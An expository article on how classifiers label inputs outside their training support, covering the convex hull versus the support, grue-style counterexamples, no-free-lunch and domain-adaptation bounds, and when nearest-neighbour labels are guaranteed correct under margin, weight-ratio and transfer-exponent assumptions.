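# How classifiers label inputs from regions unseen in training, and when distance gives the right label

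## What is an unseen region, and why do training examples not fix its labels?

In machine learning, a classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph or an email, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog". A learning algorithm, or learner, builds the classifier from training examples, which are inputs paired with their correct labels. Those examples cover only part of the space of possible inputs, but the classifier returns a label for any input in the right format, including inputs unlike anything in the training data. The problem of out-of-distribution generalization is whether, and on what grounds, we should trust those labels. It is a modern form of David Hume's problem of induction, and one of the best-known arguments about it predates machine learning.

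### Distributions, supports and distances

Learning theory treats examples as draws from a probability distribution over inputs, under which some inputs are common, some rare and some impossible. Training examples come from the *source distribution*, and the inputs that the trained classifier has to label come from the *target distribution*. Classical theory assumes the two are the same, but in practice they often differ. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) describes a spam filter trained on one person's corporate mailbox. When that person installs it at home, it is likely to flag many private emails as spam, because it learned only from professional mail.

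The *support* of a distribution is the part of input space where it can produce examples. Formally, an input lies in the support if every ball around it, however small, has positive probability. An *unseen region* is a part of input space inside the support of the target distribution but outside the support of the source distribution, which supplies the training examples. If a model learns addition from five-digit numbers only, the six-digit sums form an unseen region. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this example, in which a model can fit the five-digit sums perfectly and still fail on six-digit ones, as often happens. More source data will narrow the gaps that any finite training set leaves inside the source support, but it will never put an example in an unseen region.

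Much of the theory also assumes *covariate shift*, which means that the mix of inputs changes between source and target but the correct label of each input stays the same ($S(x) \neq T(x)$ while $S(y \mid x) = T(y \mid x)$). This is often reasonable, since a photograph of a cat shows a cat whoever took it. But the assumption barely constrains the labels in an unseen region, because it only requires the target's label for an input to match the source's, and the source never produces inputs from that region.

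A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, and the most familiar distance between two images $x$ and $z$ is the Euclidean distance, $\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - z_i)^2}$. Given a distance, the simplest classifier is the *nearest-neighbour classifier* (1-NN), which gives an input the label of its closest training example. The k-NN classifier uses the majority label among the k closest examples. We can also measure distance between the outputs of a *feature map*, a function that turns the raw input into a list of features. Like a neural network, all of these classifiers return a label even for inputs arbitrarily far from the training data.

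### Three kinds of novel input

An *out-of-distribution (OOD) input* is one that the training distribution would never or hardly ever produce. Different kinds of OOD input call for quite different responses.

Some novel inputs belong to a known class. In an example from Redko and colleagues, a classifier learns to recognize fish from underwater video of the Mediterranean and then receives video from the Indian Ocean, where fish of the same families can look very different. The right label is one the classifier has learned, but assigning it requires *extrapolation*, which is prediction outside the training support.

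Other novel inputs are corrupted versions of familiar ones, such as a photograph with blur, sensor noise or a scratch. The correct label is the clean original's label, as long as enough of the original survives. The original therefore serves as a reference point, and the input's distance from it is at least a rough measure of the damage. An Indian Ocean fish has no such reference point, because it isn't a damaged copy of a Mediterranean fish.

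Other inputs come from a new class, for which no available label is correct. In *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models*, Yousefzadeh and Mollick (2021) mention an object-recognition model that labels a radiology image of a liver as a truck, with 100% confidence. The only right response to such inputs is *abstention*, which means declining to give a label or asking a person for one.

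A classifier that handles one of these kinds well can still fail badly on another, so a single accuracy figure for "OOD inputs" can mislead. The theorems below concern known-class inputs, where every input has a correct label and that label is on the list. Even in this most favourable case, the training examples do not determine the labels in the unseen region.

### Outside the support and outside the convex hull

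"Outside the training data" can also mean outside the data's *convex hull*, which is often confused with the support. The convex hull of a set of points consists of all their weighted averages, with non-negative weights that add up to one. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Many writers call prediction inside the hull interpolation and prediction outside it extrapolation.

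The convex hull of a sample and the support of its source distribution can each contain points that the other lacks. If the source produces points only on a ring, the ring's centre is outside the support but inside the hull of a decent-sized sample. A new draw from the source is in the support but can easily fall outside the hull of the earlier sample, and in high dimensions it usually does. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers. If one of them is higher than the corresponding number in every training image, the image is outside the hull, and an image can also fall outside it in many less obvious ways.

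Yousefzadeh and Mollick report that every test image lies outside the hull in CIFAR-10, the related CIFAR-100 and MNIST (handwritten digits), as well as in some medical image sets. The test images also lie outside the hull in the hidden layers of trained networks, including the 64-dimensional last hidden layer of a 20-layer residual network, and in features from wavelets and shearlets, two standard mathematical decompositions of images. For CIFAR-10, the distance from a test image to the hull ranges from 1% to 27% of the hull's diameter.

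Yet networks classify these images well. Knowing which side of the hull an image lies on therefore helps little in predicting how hard it is to classify, since easy and hard test images all lie on the same side. When Yousefzadeh and Mollick replaced each CIFAR-10 test image with the closest point on the hull, a trained network's accuracy dropped from above 90% to 33%. Moving the images to the edge of the training data, as the hull defines it, made them much harder to classify. The move seems to corrupt the images, because the closest point on the hull is a blend of many photographs, and most of these blends look too vague for a person to recognise either.

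How far an input lies outside the hull may still matter. Yousefzadeh and Mollick cite experiments by Webb and colleagues on artificial scenes with objects that vary in size, brightness and position, in which networks tended to do worse the further the inputs were outside the hull. What counts as far also depends on the features used to measure distance. In pixel space, the CIFAR-10 test images furthest from the hull are mostly very white or very black, because those are the extreme pixel values. In the feature space of a trained network, the furthest images are arguably those that lack similar pictures in the training set, which is closer to what people mean by unfamiliar.

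Yousefzadeh and Mollick define extrapolation by the hull, so they count every one of these test images as extrapolation. Under the definition by support, labelling an ordinary CIFAR-10 test image is not extrapolation, because the test images come from the same distribution as the training images. Good accuracy on them is therefore not evidence about unseen regions.

### Two rules that fit the same data

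Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give a hypothetical example of an input that does fall outside the support. A network learns to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, and the top-left pixel happens to be red in every training image. After training, the network receives an image whose top-left pixel is yellow. The network might have learned the rule "cat or dog", or it might have learned "cat or dog, XOR the pixel's colour", where XOR (exclusive or) means that the label flips if the pixel is yellow.

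| Image | Top-left pixel | Rule "cat or dog" | Rule "cat or dog XOR colour" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | red | cat | cat |
| Dog | red | dog | dog |
| Cat | yellow | cat | dog |
| Dog | yellow | dog | cat |

The two rules disagree on every yellow-pixel image, but the training data contain only the first two kinds of image, on which they agree. More training photographs would not distinguish the rules, because each would have a red pixel too. Aaronson and colleagues point out that the two rules are nearly equally easy for a neural network to represent.

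Aaronson and colleagues point out that the standard theorems of learning don't explain why a real network won't start labeling cats as dogs because of one pixel, though they agree that nobody expects it to. Even when the training distribution, the test distribution, the sample and the set of candidate rules are all fixed, success depends on which of the rules that fit the sample the learner prefers. This preference is usually called *inductive bias*.

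The nearest-neighbour classifier (1-NN) shows this preference clearly. Suppose the top-left pixel of a test photograph changes from red to yellow. Every training image has the same red pixel there, so the change adds the same amount to the squared Euclidean distance from the photograph to every training image. The nearest neighbour therefore stays the same, and so does the label. This means 1-NN follows the "cat or dog" rule on yellow-pixel images to the extent that it labels their red-pixel versions correctly. The preference comes entirely from the choice of distance, not from the training labels. If the XOR rule were correct, 1-NN would be wrong on exactly the yellow-pixel images whose red-pixel versions it gets right.

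The philosopher Nelson Goodman found the same structure in 1946. In the version that Aaronson and colleagues use, an object is *grue* if it is green until January 1, 2030 and blue thereafter, and *bleen* if it is blue until then and green thereafter. Every observation that seems to support "emeralds are green" supports "emeralds are grue" equally well. Time plays the same role as the pixel, because all observations so far have an early date, just as all training images have a red corner. To write this as a classifier, let $t$ be the time and let $e$ be 1 for an emerald and 0 for a sapphire. The ordinary rule answers "green" when $e = 1$. The grue rule gives the same answer when $t$ is before 2030 and the opposite answer from then on.

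Goodman argued that Occam's razor doesn't by itself favour green over grue, because simplicity depends on the language. The grue rule needs an extra switch when stated in English, but for people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words, *green* is the complicated concept, since they can only express it as "grue until 2030 and bleen thereafter". Aaronson and colleagues make the same point about machine learning. One can parameterize a set of classifiers so that the XOR rule is simple to express and "cat or dog" is convoluted, and a learner that favours simple expressions will then learn the XOR rule. They think a form of the razor still applies if the world comes already divided into features, because the green rule depends on one feature and the grue rule on two, but that is an extra assumption about the world that doesn't follow from the observed emeralds.

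### The general argument

Little of this is specific to pixels or emeralds. Suppose there are two labels, 0 and 1, and let $f$ be any labelling rule. Let $U$ be the unseen region, and let $\Delta$ be the share of target inputs that fall in it. Define a second rule $g$ that agrees with $f$ outside $U$ and gives the opposite label inside $U$.

1. Source examples never fall in $U$, so a training set looks exactly the same whether $f$ or $g$ is the correct rule.
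2. The learner therefore builds the same classifier $h$ in both cases.
3. At each input in $U$, the rules $f$ and $g$ give opposite labels, so $h$ is wrong under exactly one of them.
4. The target error of $h$ under $f$ and its target error under $g$ thus add up to at least $\Delta$, and one of the two is at least $\Delta/2$.

If all target inputs lie in the unseen region, the learner does no better than random guessing under at least one of the rules. The covariate shift assumption holds under both rules, since each gives an input the same label in source and target. Unlabelled target examples don't help the learner choose between $f$ and $g$, because they look the same under both. The argument's only substantive premise is that $f$ and $g are both possible. Anyone who wants a guarantee in an unseen region has to reject this premise and specify which rules are impossible.

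David Wolpert's 1996 *no-free-lunch* theorem extends the pairing of $f$ with $g$ to an average over all possible rules. In the simplest version, $u$ inputs are missing from the training set, and there are $2^u$ ways to label them with two labels, all consistent with the training data. Whatever label a classifier gives to one of these inputs, exactly half of the $2^u$ labellings agree with it. Every learner therefore has an error of one half outside the training set, averaged over all labellings. This includes 1-NN, the best neural network, and a learner that always predicts the opposite of that network.

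A good objection to the theorem is that its average gives every labelling equal weight, even though nearly all of the $2^u$ labellings are noise that no one would ever meet. The theorem concerns every input missing from the training set, so taken at face value it would also rule out ordinary learning inside the support, which plainly works. A sensible reading is that some learners do better than others in this world because their inductive biases match it, and that the training labels alone cannot provide this match. The objection leaves open whether a short list of sensible candidate rules would remove the problem.

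### A short list of rules is enough to fail

A short list of candidate rules does help inside the support. Yang and colleagues prove a positive theorem for a finite list when the source distribution has full support, meaning that it can produce every possible input. Suppose there are $M$ rules, and let $\alpha$ be the smallest probability, over all pairs of rules, that a source example falls where the two disagree. Full support makes $\alpha$ greater than zero. Once the sample contains a disagreement point for each pair, only the correct rule still fits, and the chance that $n$ examples miss some pair is at most $M(M-1)(1-\alpha)^n$. With ten rules and $\alpha = 0.01$, about 750 examples bring that chance below 5%. With $\alpha = 0.0001$, it takes about 75,000. An unseen region can make $\alpha = 0$, in which case adding examples does not lower the bound.

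Aaronson and colleagues describe the same slide from hard to impossible for infinite sets of rules. They use a quantity called the weight ratio, which for a tolerated error $\epsilon$ is

$$\rho(\epsilon) = \inf_{E:\ \Pr_T[E] \ge \epsilon} \frac{\Pr_S[E]}{\Pr_T[E]},$$

where $E$ ranges over sets of inputs that make up at least a share $\epsilon$ of the target. If a rule errs on a share $\epsilon$ of target inputs, it must err on at least $\epsilon\rho$ of source inputs, so enough source examples will expose it. The number of examples that suffices grows roughly like $1/(\epsilon\rho)$, multiplied by a measure of how rich the set of rules is. For the yellow pixel, take $E$ to be the images with a yellow corner. The source probability of $E$ is zero, hence $\rho$ is zero, and the theorem no longer applies. Aaronson and colleagues concede that this is the situation in most of the cases people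 care about.

Yang and colleagues prove that learning can fail when the source distribution lacks full support, even if it covers infinitely many inputs. They consider a countably infinite input space, two labels, any set of at least three candidate rules, and a target distribution that gives every input positive probability. There is then a source distribution with infinite support and an error level $\epsilon > 0$ such that, for every learner and every sample size, some rule in the set, if it is the true one, gives the learner a target error above $\epsilon$ with probability at least one half.

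Among any three of the rules, at least two agree at each input, because there are only two labels. The input space is infinite, so some pair of these rules, $u$ and $v$, agrees on infinitely many inputs. Suppose the source distribution produces only inputs from that set. The learner then receives the same training data under $u$ as under $v$. The two rules differ somewhere, and the target distribution gives that place some positive probability $\Delta$. As before, for every possible sample, the classifier's error exceeds any chosen $\epsilon < \Delta/2$ under at least one of the two rules. The two failure probabilities therefore add up to at least one, so one of them is at least a half.

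The theorem lets an adversary pick the source distribution to suit the set of rules. A different source with the same number of possible inputs might have been enough to tell all the rules apart, so the theorem doesn't show that every learner facing an unseen region must fail. It does show that neither a small set of rules nor a source with infinitely many different inputs is a guarantee by itself. Yang and colleagues prove a companion result for plain training sets: for any set of more than two rules and any training size, there is a training set of that size from which no learner can identify every rule in the set. They conclude that a guarantee depends on both the rules and how the training inputs relate to the rest.

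A learner may still be right when the evidence does not settle which rule is true. In another example from Yang and colleagues, the inputs are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the candidates are the rule "always 0" plus, for each number $i$, the rule "1 at $i$ and 0 elsewhere". Suppose "always 0" is true and the learner tries it first. The learner is right from the start and never changes its answer, but after any finite number of examples, infinitely many other candidates still fit the data. It succeeded because of the order in which it tried the rules. A learner that tried one of those other candidates first would have kept it after seeing the same data.

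### What domain adaptation theory offers

*Domain adaptation* is the branch of learning theory that deals with a change from source to target while the task stays the same. Its central result comes from Shai Ben-David and co-authors, in papers from 2007 and 2010. In place of a list of excluded rules, it measures how different the two distributions are. As Redko and colleagues present it, and leaving out a term for sampling error, every classifier $h$ in a set $H$ satisfies

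$$\mathrm{err}_T(h) \;\le\; \mathrm{err}_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_H(S,T) + \lambda .$$

Here $\mathrm{err}_S$ and $\mathrm{err}_T$ are the error rates on source and target. The *discrepancy* $d_H$ is twice the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers in $H$, between the pair's disagreement rates on source and target inputs. The *joint error* $\lambda$ is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in $H$ can reach. We can estimate the discrepancy from unlabelled inputs, essentially by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The better this classifier does, the larger the discrepancy. Estimating the joint error generally requires some target labels.

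The yellow pixel example shows that this bound can be vacuous. Suppose $H$ contains the XOR rule and "cat or dog", which is the correct rule, and every target image has a yellow corner. The joint error is 0 because "cat or dog" is right everywhere, and a well-trained classifier also has a source error of 0. But the two rules agree on every source image and disagree on every target image, so the discrepancy takes its largest possible value, 2, and the bound is $0 + 1 + 0 = 1$. No error rate exceeds 1, so this bound would hold without any data. Aaronson and colleagues make this criticism of discrepancy bounds in general, using the single flipped pixel as their example.

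The bound must hold for every classifier in $H$, and one of them, the XOR rule, has source error 0 and target error 1, so no smaller bound would be correct. Dropping the XOR rule from $H$ would make the bound informative, but that requires deciding beforehand that the pixel doesn't matter. With a large neural network that is hard to decide, because a set of classifiers rich enough to recognise the unseen region will usually contain a pair that differs only there. Redko and colleagues show a milder case of the same effect. Linear classifiers cannot separate their mixed source and target samples, but nonlinear ones separate them fairly well, so the measured discrepancy rises with the richness of $H$.

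In 2010, Ben-David and co-authors asked whether a better algorithm could avoid the discrepancy term, perhaps by using unlabelled target inputs. They proved two impossibility theorems, which Redko and colleagues restate. Both theorems assume covariate shift and allow the learner any number of labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs. Each shows that, for some distributions, every learner has at least one labelling rule under which its target error is at least one half, with probability at least one half.

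The first theorem covers the case where the joint error is small but the discrepancy can be large. For example, let $H$ contain the threshold rules on a line, which assign 0 to everything left of a threshold and 1 to everything right of it. Suppose all source examples are at one point and have the label 0, and all target inputs are at another point further right. A threshold between the two points makes the target label 1, and a threshold to the right of both makes it 0. In either case a rule in $H$ labels both points correctly, so the joint error is zero, and nothing available to the learner shows which target label is correct.

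The second theorem keeps the discrepancy small and lets the joint error be large. An example is a line of many points, with a randomly chosen half in the source and the other half in the target. For a simple set of classifiers, such as intervals, the discrepancy is small because any interval contains about the same share of each half. But the supports don't overlap, so the labels on the target half can be anything. Every target point has source points close by on either side, but this closeness determines its label only under an assumption that ties labels to distance, such as a *margin* (the smallest distance between two class regions, the parts of the support that carry different correct labels) wider than the spacing of the points.

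Redko and colleagues conclude that a small discrepancy and a small joint error are both necessary for successful adaptation and are together sufficient. They also conclude that covariate shift, the most common assumption, can replace neither condition and adds nothing once both hold. Aaronson and colleagues consider the small-discrepancy condition far too strong and say it is almost never met in the cases that matter. The two positions are compatible, because the condition is necessary only for a guarantee that covers every labelling rule the assumptions allow. A particular learner can still do well on a particular problem when the discrepancy is maximal, as 1-NN does with the yellow pixel, if its inductive bias suits the problem. Aaronson and colleagues therefore propose comparing source and target only on the features that the learned rule and the correct rule use. Their guarantee must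 include the learned rule's features because a learner that has picked up the XOR rule uses the pixel, where the two distributions do not overlap.

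## When does copying the label of the nearest training example give the right answer?

The nearest-neighbour classifier (1-NN) relies on the assumption that inputs close to each other have the same label, which excludes some of the possible labelling rules in an unseen region. How close the inputs must be depends on the margin between the class regions, and the distance follows from a geometric argument.

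### The half-margin argument

Let $m$ be the margin, so any two points of the source support with different correct labels are at least $m$ apart. Let $d(x,z)$ be the distance between $x$ and $z$. Let $x$ be a new input, inside or outside the source support, with correct label $y$. If $d(x,a) < m/2$ for some point $a$ in the class region of $y$, then that region is closer to $x$ than any region with another label.

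To prove this, let $b$ be any point in a region with another label. By the triangle inequality, a detour through $x$ cannot be shorter than the direct route from $a$ to $b$, so

$$m \;\le\; d(a,b) \;\le\; d(a,x) + d(x,b).$$

Therefore $d(x,b) \ge m - d(a,x) > m/2 > d(a,x)$, so every wrongly labelled point is further from $x$ than $a$ is. The argument works for any distance that satisfies the triangle inequality.

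1-NN has only a finite sample of each region, which slightly reduces the distance over which it is guaranteed to be right. Suppose every point of a class region has a training example of that class within $\delta$, and let $t = d(a,x)$. Then some correctly labelled example lies within $t + \delta$ of $x$, while every example with another label is at least $m - t$ away. So 1-NN is right whenever $t < (m - \delta)/2$.

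In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) prove essentially the same fact to study small perturbations of images. They score each class by the distance from the input to that class's region, divided by $r$, where $r$ is half the margin. At a point in the region of class $y$, the score of $y$ is 0 and every other score is at least 2. Moving the input by less than $r$ changes each score by less than 1, so $y$ keeps the lowest score. They point out that this nearest-region classifier matches 1-NN only in the limit of infinite data or when the class regions are known.

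### The premise that training data cannot check

The argument holds only if there is a margin and $x$ lies near the region of its correct label. We call the second requirement the right-side condition. We can estimate the margin from labelled source examples, but we can't check the right-side condition without knowing $y$, the label we want the classifier to predict.

We can tell from the training set that $x$ lies within half a margin of, say, the "cat" region. No other region can then be as close, so 1-NN unambiguously labels $x$ "cat", but this label is wrong if $x$ is actually a dog.

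The right-side condition is often reasonable for corrupted inputs. Someone who adds faint noise to a photograph of a dog assumes it still shows a dog. For a fish from another ocean, the condition depends on whether the fish looks more like its own family than like any other, which can't be assumed. The condition can also fail at a tiny distance, as it would for the yellow-pixel images if the XOR rule were true.

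The right-side condition is unnecessary under the stronger assumption that the margin holds for source and target together, so that any two inputs with different labels, seen or unseen, are at least $m$ apart. Any input whose nearest training example is closer than $m$ must then share that example's label. This doubles the distance at which copying is safe, but source data alone cannot confirm the assumption. The assumption also rules out a target distribution that fills the space between two classes without a break, because the label would have to change between two inputs closer than $m$.

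### An example on a line

Suppose the inputs are numbers. Class A fills the interval from 0 to 1 and class B fills the interval from 5 to 6, so the margin is 4. With a dense training sample, 1-NN puts its boundary halfway across the gap, at 3.

Now let new inputs fall uniformly in the gap between 1 and 5, and let the true boundary be at some number $b$ in the gap, with A to its left and B to its right. 1-NN is wrong exactly on the inputs between $b$ and 3, so its error on the new inputs is

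$$\frac{|b-3|}{4}.$$

If $b = 2$, the error is one quarter, because 1-NN misclassifies the inputs between 2 and 3. These belong to B but are more than half a margin from B's nearest training example. The half-margin argument covers the other three quarters of the gap. The error is largest, at one half, when $b = 1$ or $b = 5$. This maximum holds only if there is a single boundary with A on its left. If B filled the left half of the gap and A the right half, 1-NN would be wrong on every new input.

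A wider margin doesn't help here. If we multiply all the numbers by ten, the margin becomes 40, the 1-NN boundary moves to 30, and a true boundary at 20 again gives an error of a quarter. The training data determine where the gap is, and a wider gap leaves more room for inputs whose labels the data don't determine.

An input at −10 also gets the label A, because its nearest training example is at 0, ten units away, while the nearest B example is fifteen units away. But −10 is far more than half a margin from either class, so this label is not guaranteed to be correct. Suppose the numbers are temperatures on some scale, A means "comfortable" and B means "uncomfortable". The correct label at −10 is probably B, because there is another boundary on the cold side, where the source never produced an example.

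### Labels that change gradually

An input often doesn't determine its label, as with a blurry digit that could be a 1 or a 7. With two labels, 0 and 1, let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that the label at $x$ is 1. The best possible classifier, the *Bayes classifier*, predicts 1 when $\eta(x) \ge 1/2$ and 0 otherwise.

The labels are *Lipschitz* with constant $L$ if

$$|\eta(x) - \eta(z)| \le L \, d(x,z)$$

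for all inputs $x$ and $z$. If $\eta$ takes only the values 0 and 1, this is the assumption of a margin of $1/L$ among all inputs, seen and unseen. If $\eta$ can take values in between, the half-margin distance returns in a new form. When $\eta(a) = 1$ at a source point $a$ and $x$ is closer to $a$ than $1/(2L)$, then $\eta(x) > 1/2$, so the label of $a$ is the best answer at $x$. The right-side condition now follows from the assumption about $\eta$.

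$L$ is hard to know because source data can give a lower bound on it but not an upper bound. On the line, let A be label 0 and B label 1. Since $\eta$ climbs from 0 to 1 over a gap of length 4, $L$ must be at least 1/4. If $L$ is exactly 1/4, then $\eta$ must rise in a straight line, $\eta(x) = (x-1)/4$, and the best boundary is at 3, where 1-NN puts it. If $L$ is 1, we can guarantee that 1-NN is right only for inputs within half a unit of either class, which make up a quarter of the gap.

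A sharp boundary inside the gap, such as $b = 2$, violates the Lipschitz condition for every $L$. A weaker condition, *probabilistic Lipschitzness*, tolerates exceptions as long as they are rare:

$$\Pr_{x \sim T}\big[\text{some } z \text{ has } |\eta(x)-\eta(z)| > L\, d(x,z)\big] \le \phi(L),$$

where $T$ is the target distribution and $\phi(L)$ shrinks as $L$ grows. With $b = 2$ and new inputs uniform on the gap, the exceptions are the inputs within $1/L$ of the boundary, and for $L \ge 1$ their share is $1/(2L)$. For $L = 10$, that is 5% of inputs. But a boundary at $b = 4$ satisfies the condition with exactly the same shares. Probabilistic Lipschitzness limits how many inputs lie close to the boundary, and it gives no information about where the boundary is. To find it, 1-NN needs source examples on both sides.

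### Weight ratio

Ben-David, Shalev-Shwartz and Urner (2012), in *Domain adaptation—can quantity compensate for quality?*, asked whether a larger source sample can replace a sample from the target. For 1-NN they found that it can, under covariate shift, a Lipschitz-type condition and a lower bound on the weight ratio. Their weight ratio has no tolerated error $\epsilon$ and compares the two distributions only on a family $\mathcal{B}$ of simple sets, such as boxes:

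$$C_{\mathcal{B}}(S,T) = \inf_{b \in \mathcal{B},\ T(b) > 0} \frac{S(b)}{T(b)} .$$

If this ratio is 0.1, every box is at least a tenth as likely under the source as under the target.

The simplest case that shows why it suffices has noiseless labels, a margin $m$ that holds across source and target together, and inputs in a $p$-dimensional unit cube.

1. Cut the cube into $K$ equal boxes whose diagonals are shorter than $m$.
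2. If a target input falls in a box that contains a source example, its nearest example is closer than $m$ and therefore has the right label. 1-NN can err only in boxes without any source examples.
3. A target input falls in a given box $b$, and all $n$ source examples miss that box, with probability $T(b)(1-S(b))^n$. Writing $C$ for the weight ratio, this is at most $T(b)\,e^{-nC\,T(b)}$, which never exceeds $1/(enC)$.
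4. Adding up the boxes gives an expected target error of at most $K/(enC)$.

For a margin of 0.15 in two dimensions, a hundred boxes are enough. With $C = 1$ and a thousand source examples the bound is 3.7%, and with $C = 0.1$ it takes ten thousand examples to reach the same figure, so a poorer source needs a proportionally larger sample. Adding dimensions increases the required sample much more. In ten dimensions the same margin needs about $2.7 \times 10^{13}$ boxes, although boxes that have zero probability under the target don't count, which helps if real inputs occupy a thin part of the space.

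With noisy labels, 1-NN can't match the Bayes classifier even with unlimited data, because it copies the noise in a single example. If 20% of labels are wrong at random, the copied label differs from a fresh one 32% of the time. In general, 1-NN's error rate with unlimited data is at most twice the Bayes error. k-NN avoids copying a single example's noise by averaging over more neighbours.

A positive weight ratio on boxes of every size requires the source support to contain the target support, because any unseen region contains a small box with positive target probability and zero source probability, which makes the ratio zero. The four steps above use boxes of only one size, though, so they still work if an unseen region is so narrow that every box touching it also receives source examples. Under the margin assumption, the unseen points in each box have the same label as those examples.

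The guarantee also applies only to learners that can fit a boundary of any shape to the data. Redko and colleagues list a hardness result from the same work for learners that must pick their classifier from a fixed set. Such a learner sometimes needs target data even when covariate shift, a bounded weight ratio and Lipschitz labels all hold.

### Transfer exponent

A source can also cover the target ever more thinly near some point without leaving it out. Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, measure this with the *transfer exponent* $\gamma$, the smallest number for which some constant $c > 0$ satisfies

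$$S(B(x,r)) \;\ge\; c\, r^{\gamma}\, T(B(x,r))$$

for almost every target input $x$ and every radius $r$. Here $B(x,r)$ is the ball of radius $r$ around $x$, and the radius is a fraction of the diameter of the input space. A value of $\gamma = 0$ means that the weight ratio over balls is bounded away from zero. A larger $\gamma$ means that source examples become scarcer, relative to target inputs, as we zoom in.

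For example, let the target be uniform between −1 and 1, and let the source density at $x$ be $|x|$, so the source almost never produces inputs near 0. The interval from −0.01 to 0.01 contains 1% of target inputs and 0.01% of source inputs. As the interval around 0 narrows, the ratio of source to target probability falls in proportion to the interval's width. The weight ratio over all intervals is therefore zero, but $\gamma$ is only 1.

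The exponent also depends on the direction of transfer. If the source fills a cube and the target lies on a flat plane through it, $\gamma$ is again 1, because balls around a point on the plane always contain part of the cube. Swapping the source and target makes $\gamma$ infinite. Kpotufe and Martinet use the same source and target to criticise discrepancy bounds, since for linear classifiers the discrepancy term alone is at least one half, even though learning from the source works.

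Their main theorem translates $\gamma$ into sample sizes. It assumes that $\eta$ changes by at most a multiple of $d(x,z)^\alpha$ between $x$ and $z$ (with $\alpha = 1$ this is the Lipschitz condition), and that the share of target inputs with $\eta$ within $t$ of one half, other than exact ties, is at most a multiple of $t^\beta$. For a target spread fairly evenly over $p$ dimensions, k-NN with a suitable $k$ has an error above the Bayes error of order

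$$\Big(n_S^{\,q/(q+\gamma/\alpha)} + n_T\Big)^{-(\beta+1)/q}, \qquad q = 2 + p/\alpha ,$$

where $n_S$ and $n_T$ are the numbers of labelled source and target examples. Take $p = \alpha = \beta = 1$ and no target labels. To cut the excess error to a tenth, we need about 32 times as much source data if $\gamma = 0$, a hundred times as much if $\gamma = 1$ and a thousand times as much if $\gamma = 3$. In the last case a million source examples are worth about a thousand target examples, constants aside. Kpotufe and Martinet also prove a matching lower bound: in the worst case no learner does better by more than a constant factor, even one that knows both input distributions exactly. Unlabelled data therefore don't improve the rate under these assumptions.

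If the target leaves the source support, $\gamma$ is infinite and the source term stops growing with $n_S$. Kpotufe and Martinet extend the theorem to a target that the source only partly covers. If the inequality above fails on a share $\epsilon$ of target inputs, the excess error gains a term of at most $\epsilon$, which is smaller if there are enough target labels to learn that part directly. With source labels alone, the extension allows for the uncovered inputs to be mislabeled.

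*Phase Transition in Nonparametric Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds* (2025) shows the same split in a simulation where the task is to predict a number instead of a label. The simulation, in five dimensions, compares an estimator that uses source and target data with one that uses only target data. At a test point inside both supports, the source data reduced the error considerably when target data were scarce. At a point outside the source support, the two estimators performed equally well.

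$\gamma$ can be infinite even when no region is unseen. *Transfer Learning under Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that this happens when the target has heavier tails than the source, so that the more extreme an input is, the rarer it is in the source relative to the target. It proposes letting k-NN use more neighbours where the source is dense and fewer where it is thin. *Nearest-Neighbour Matching on Unbounded Supports and Covariate Shift Transfer* (2026) also allows heavier target tails and extends nearest-neighbour rates to unbounded supports. These results allow thinner source coverage, but they don't address regions with no coverage.

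### Borrowing from a covered point nearby

*Harnessing the Power of Vicinity-Informed Analysis for Classification under Covariate Shift* (Fujikawa, Akimoto and colleagues, 2024) proves a guarantee without requiring the source support to contain the target support. The guarantee depends on whether the source covers some point in a *vicinity* of $x$, rather than $x$ itself. The vicinity is a ball small enough that the best label is the same throughout. If $\eta$ is Lipschitz with constant $L$, it contains the points $z$ with $2L\,d(x,z) < |\eta(x) - 1/2|$, so it is large where the label is clear and shrinks to nothing at the decision boundary.

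In Fujikawa and colleagues' worked example, the source is uniform between −7/8 and 7/8, the target is uniform between −1 and 1, and $\eta(x) = (x+1)/2$. An eighth of target inputs fall outside the source support, so $\gamma$ is infinite. But these inputs are far from the true boundary at 0. At $x = 1$ the vicinity extends down to 1/2, well inside the source support. Their version of the exponent is therefore finite, and k-NN's error approaches the Bayes error as the amount of source data grows.

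They checked this on similar synthetic data with ten target examples and between 256 and 262,144 source examples. As the source sample grew, the excess error kept falling when they chose $k$ by their theory, but stayed flat when they chose it by an earlier theory that requires full coverage. Under the earlier theory, source examples have no value here, so its $k$ doesn't grow with the source sample and the noise never averages out.

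The unseen region in this example is a thin strip on the outer edge of each class, where the label is clearest. The gap between A and B is harder because the boundary runs through it. Even if $\eta$ rises in a straight line there, so that 1-NN has the best possible boundary, the vicinities reach the source only for inputs within two thirds of a unit of either class. In the middle two thirds of the gap, the condition fails and the new exponent is also infinite. Fujikawa and colleagues acknowledge that their method may give no guarantee when the supports are far apart. The size of a vicinity also depends on $\eta$ at the unseen input, so the right-side condition still applies.

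### What k-NN converges to outside the support

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, define the *neighbourhood-preserving Bayes optimal classifier*. It describes how a nearest-neighbour method labels an unseen region given unlimited source data, whether or not those labels are correct. Inside the support, it gives the Bayes classifier's label. Outside, it copies the best label at the nearest point of the support. On the line, it is the rule with its boundary at 3.

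"Optimal" here refers to accuracy on the support and robustness around it. The classifier gives the same label to a support point and to every input closer to that point than to any support point with a different best label. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that no equally accurate classifier can keep its labels over strictly larger regions around every support point. This is a good reason to prefer the classifier if an adversary may slightly alter familiar inputs, but it gives no reason to think that the nearer side's label is correct for a genuinely new input in the gap.

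Convergence to this classifier also requires more neighbours than ordinary accuracy does. $k$ must grow without limit while $k/n$ goes to zero to approach the Bayes error on the support, but it must grow faster than $\log n$ to get the label right throughout the surrounding regions as well. If the labels are noisy and $k$ is smaller than this, some group of neighbours in a large sample will probably have the wrong majority label.

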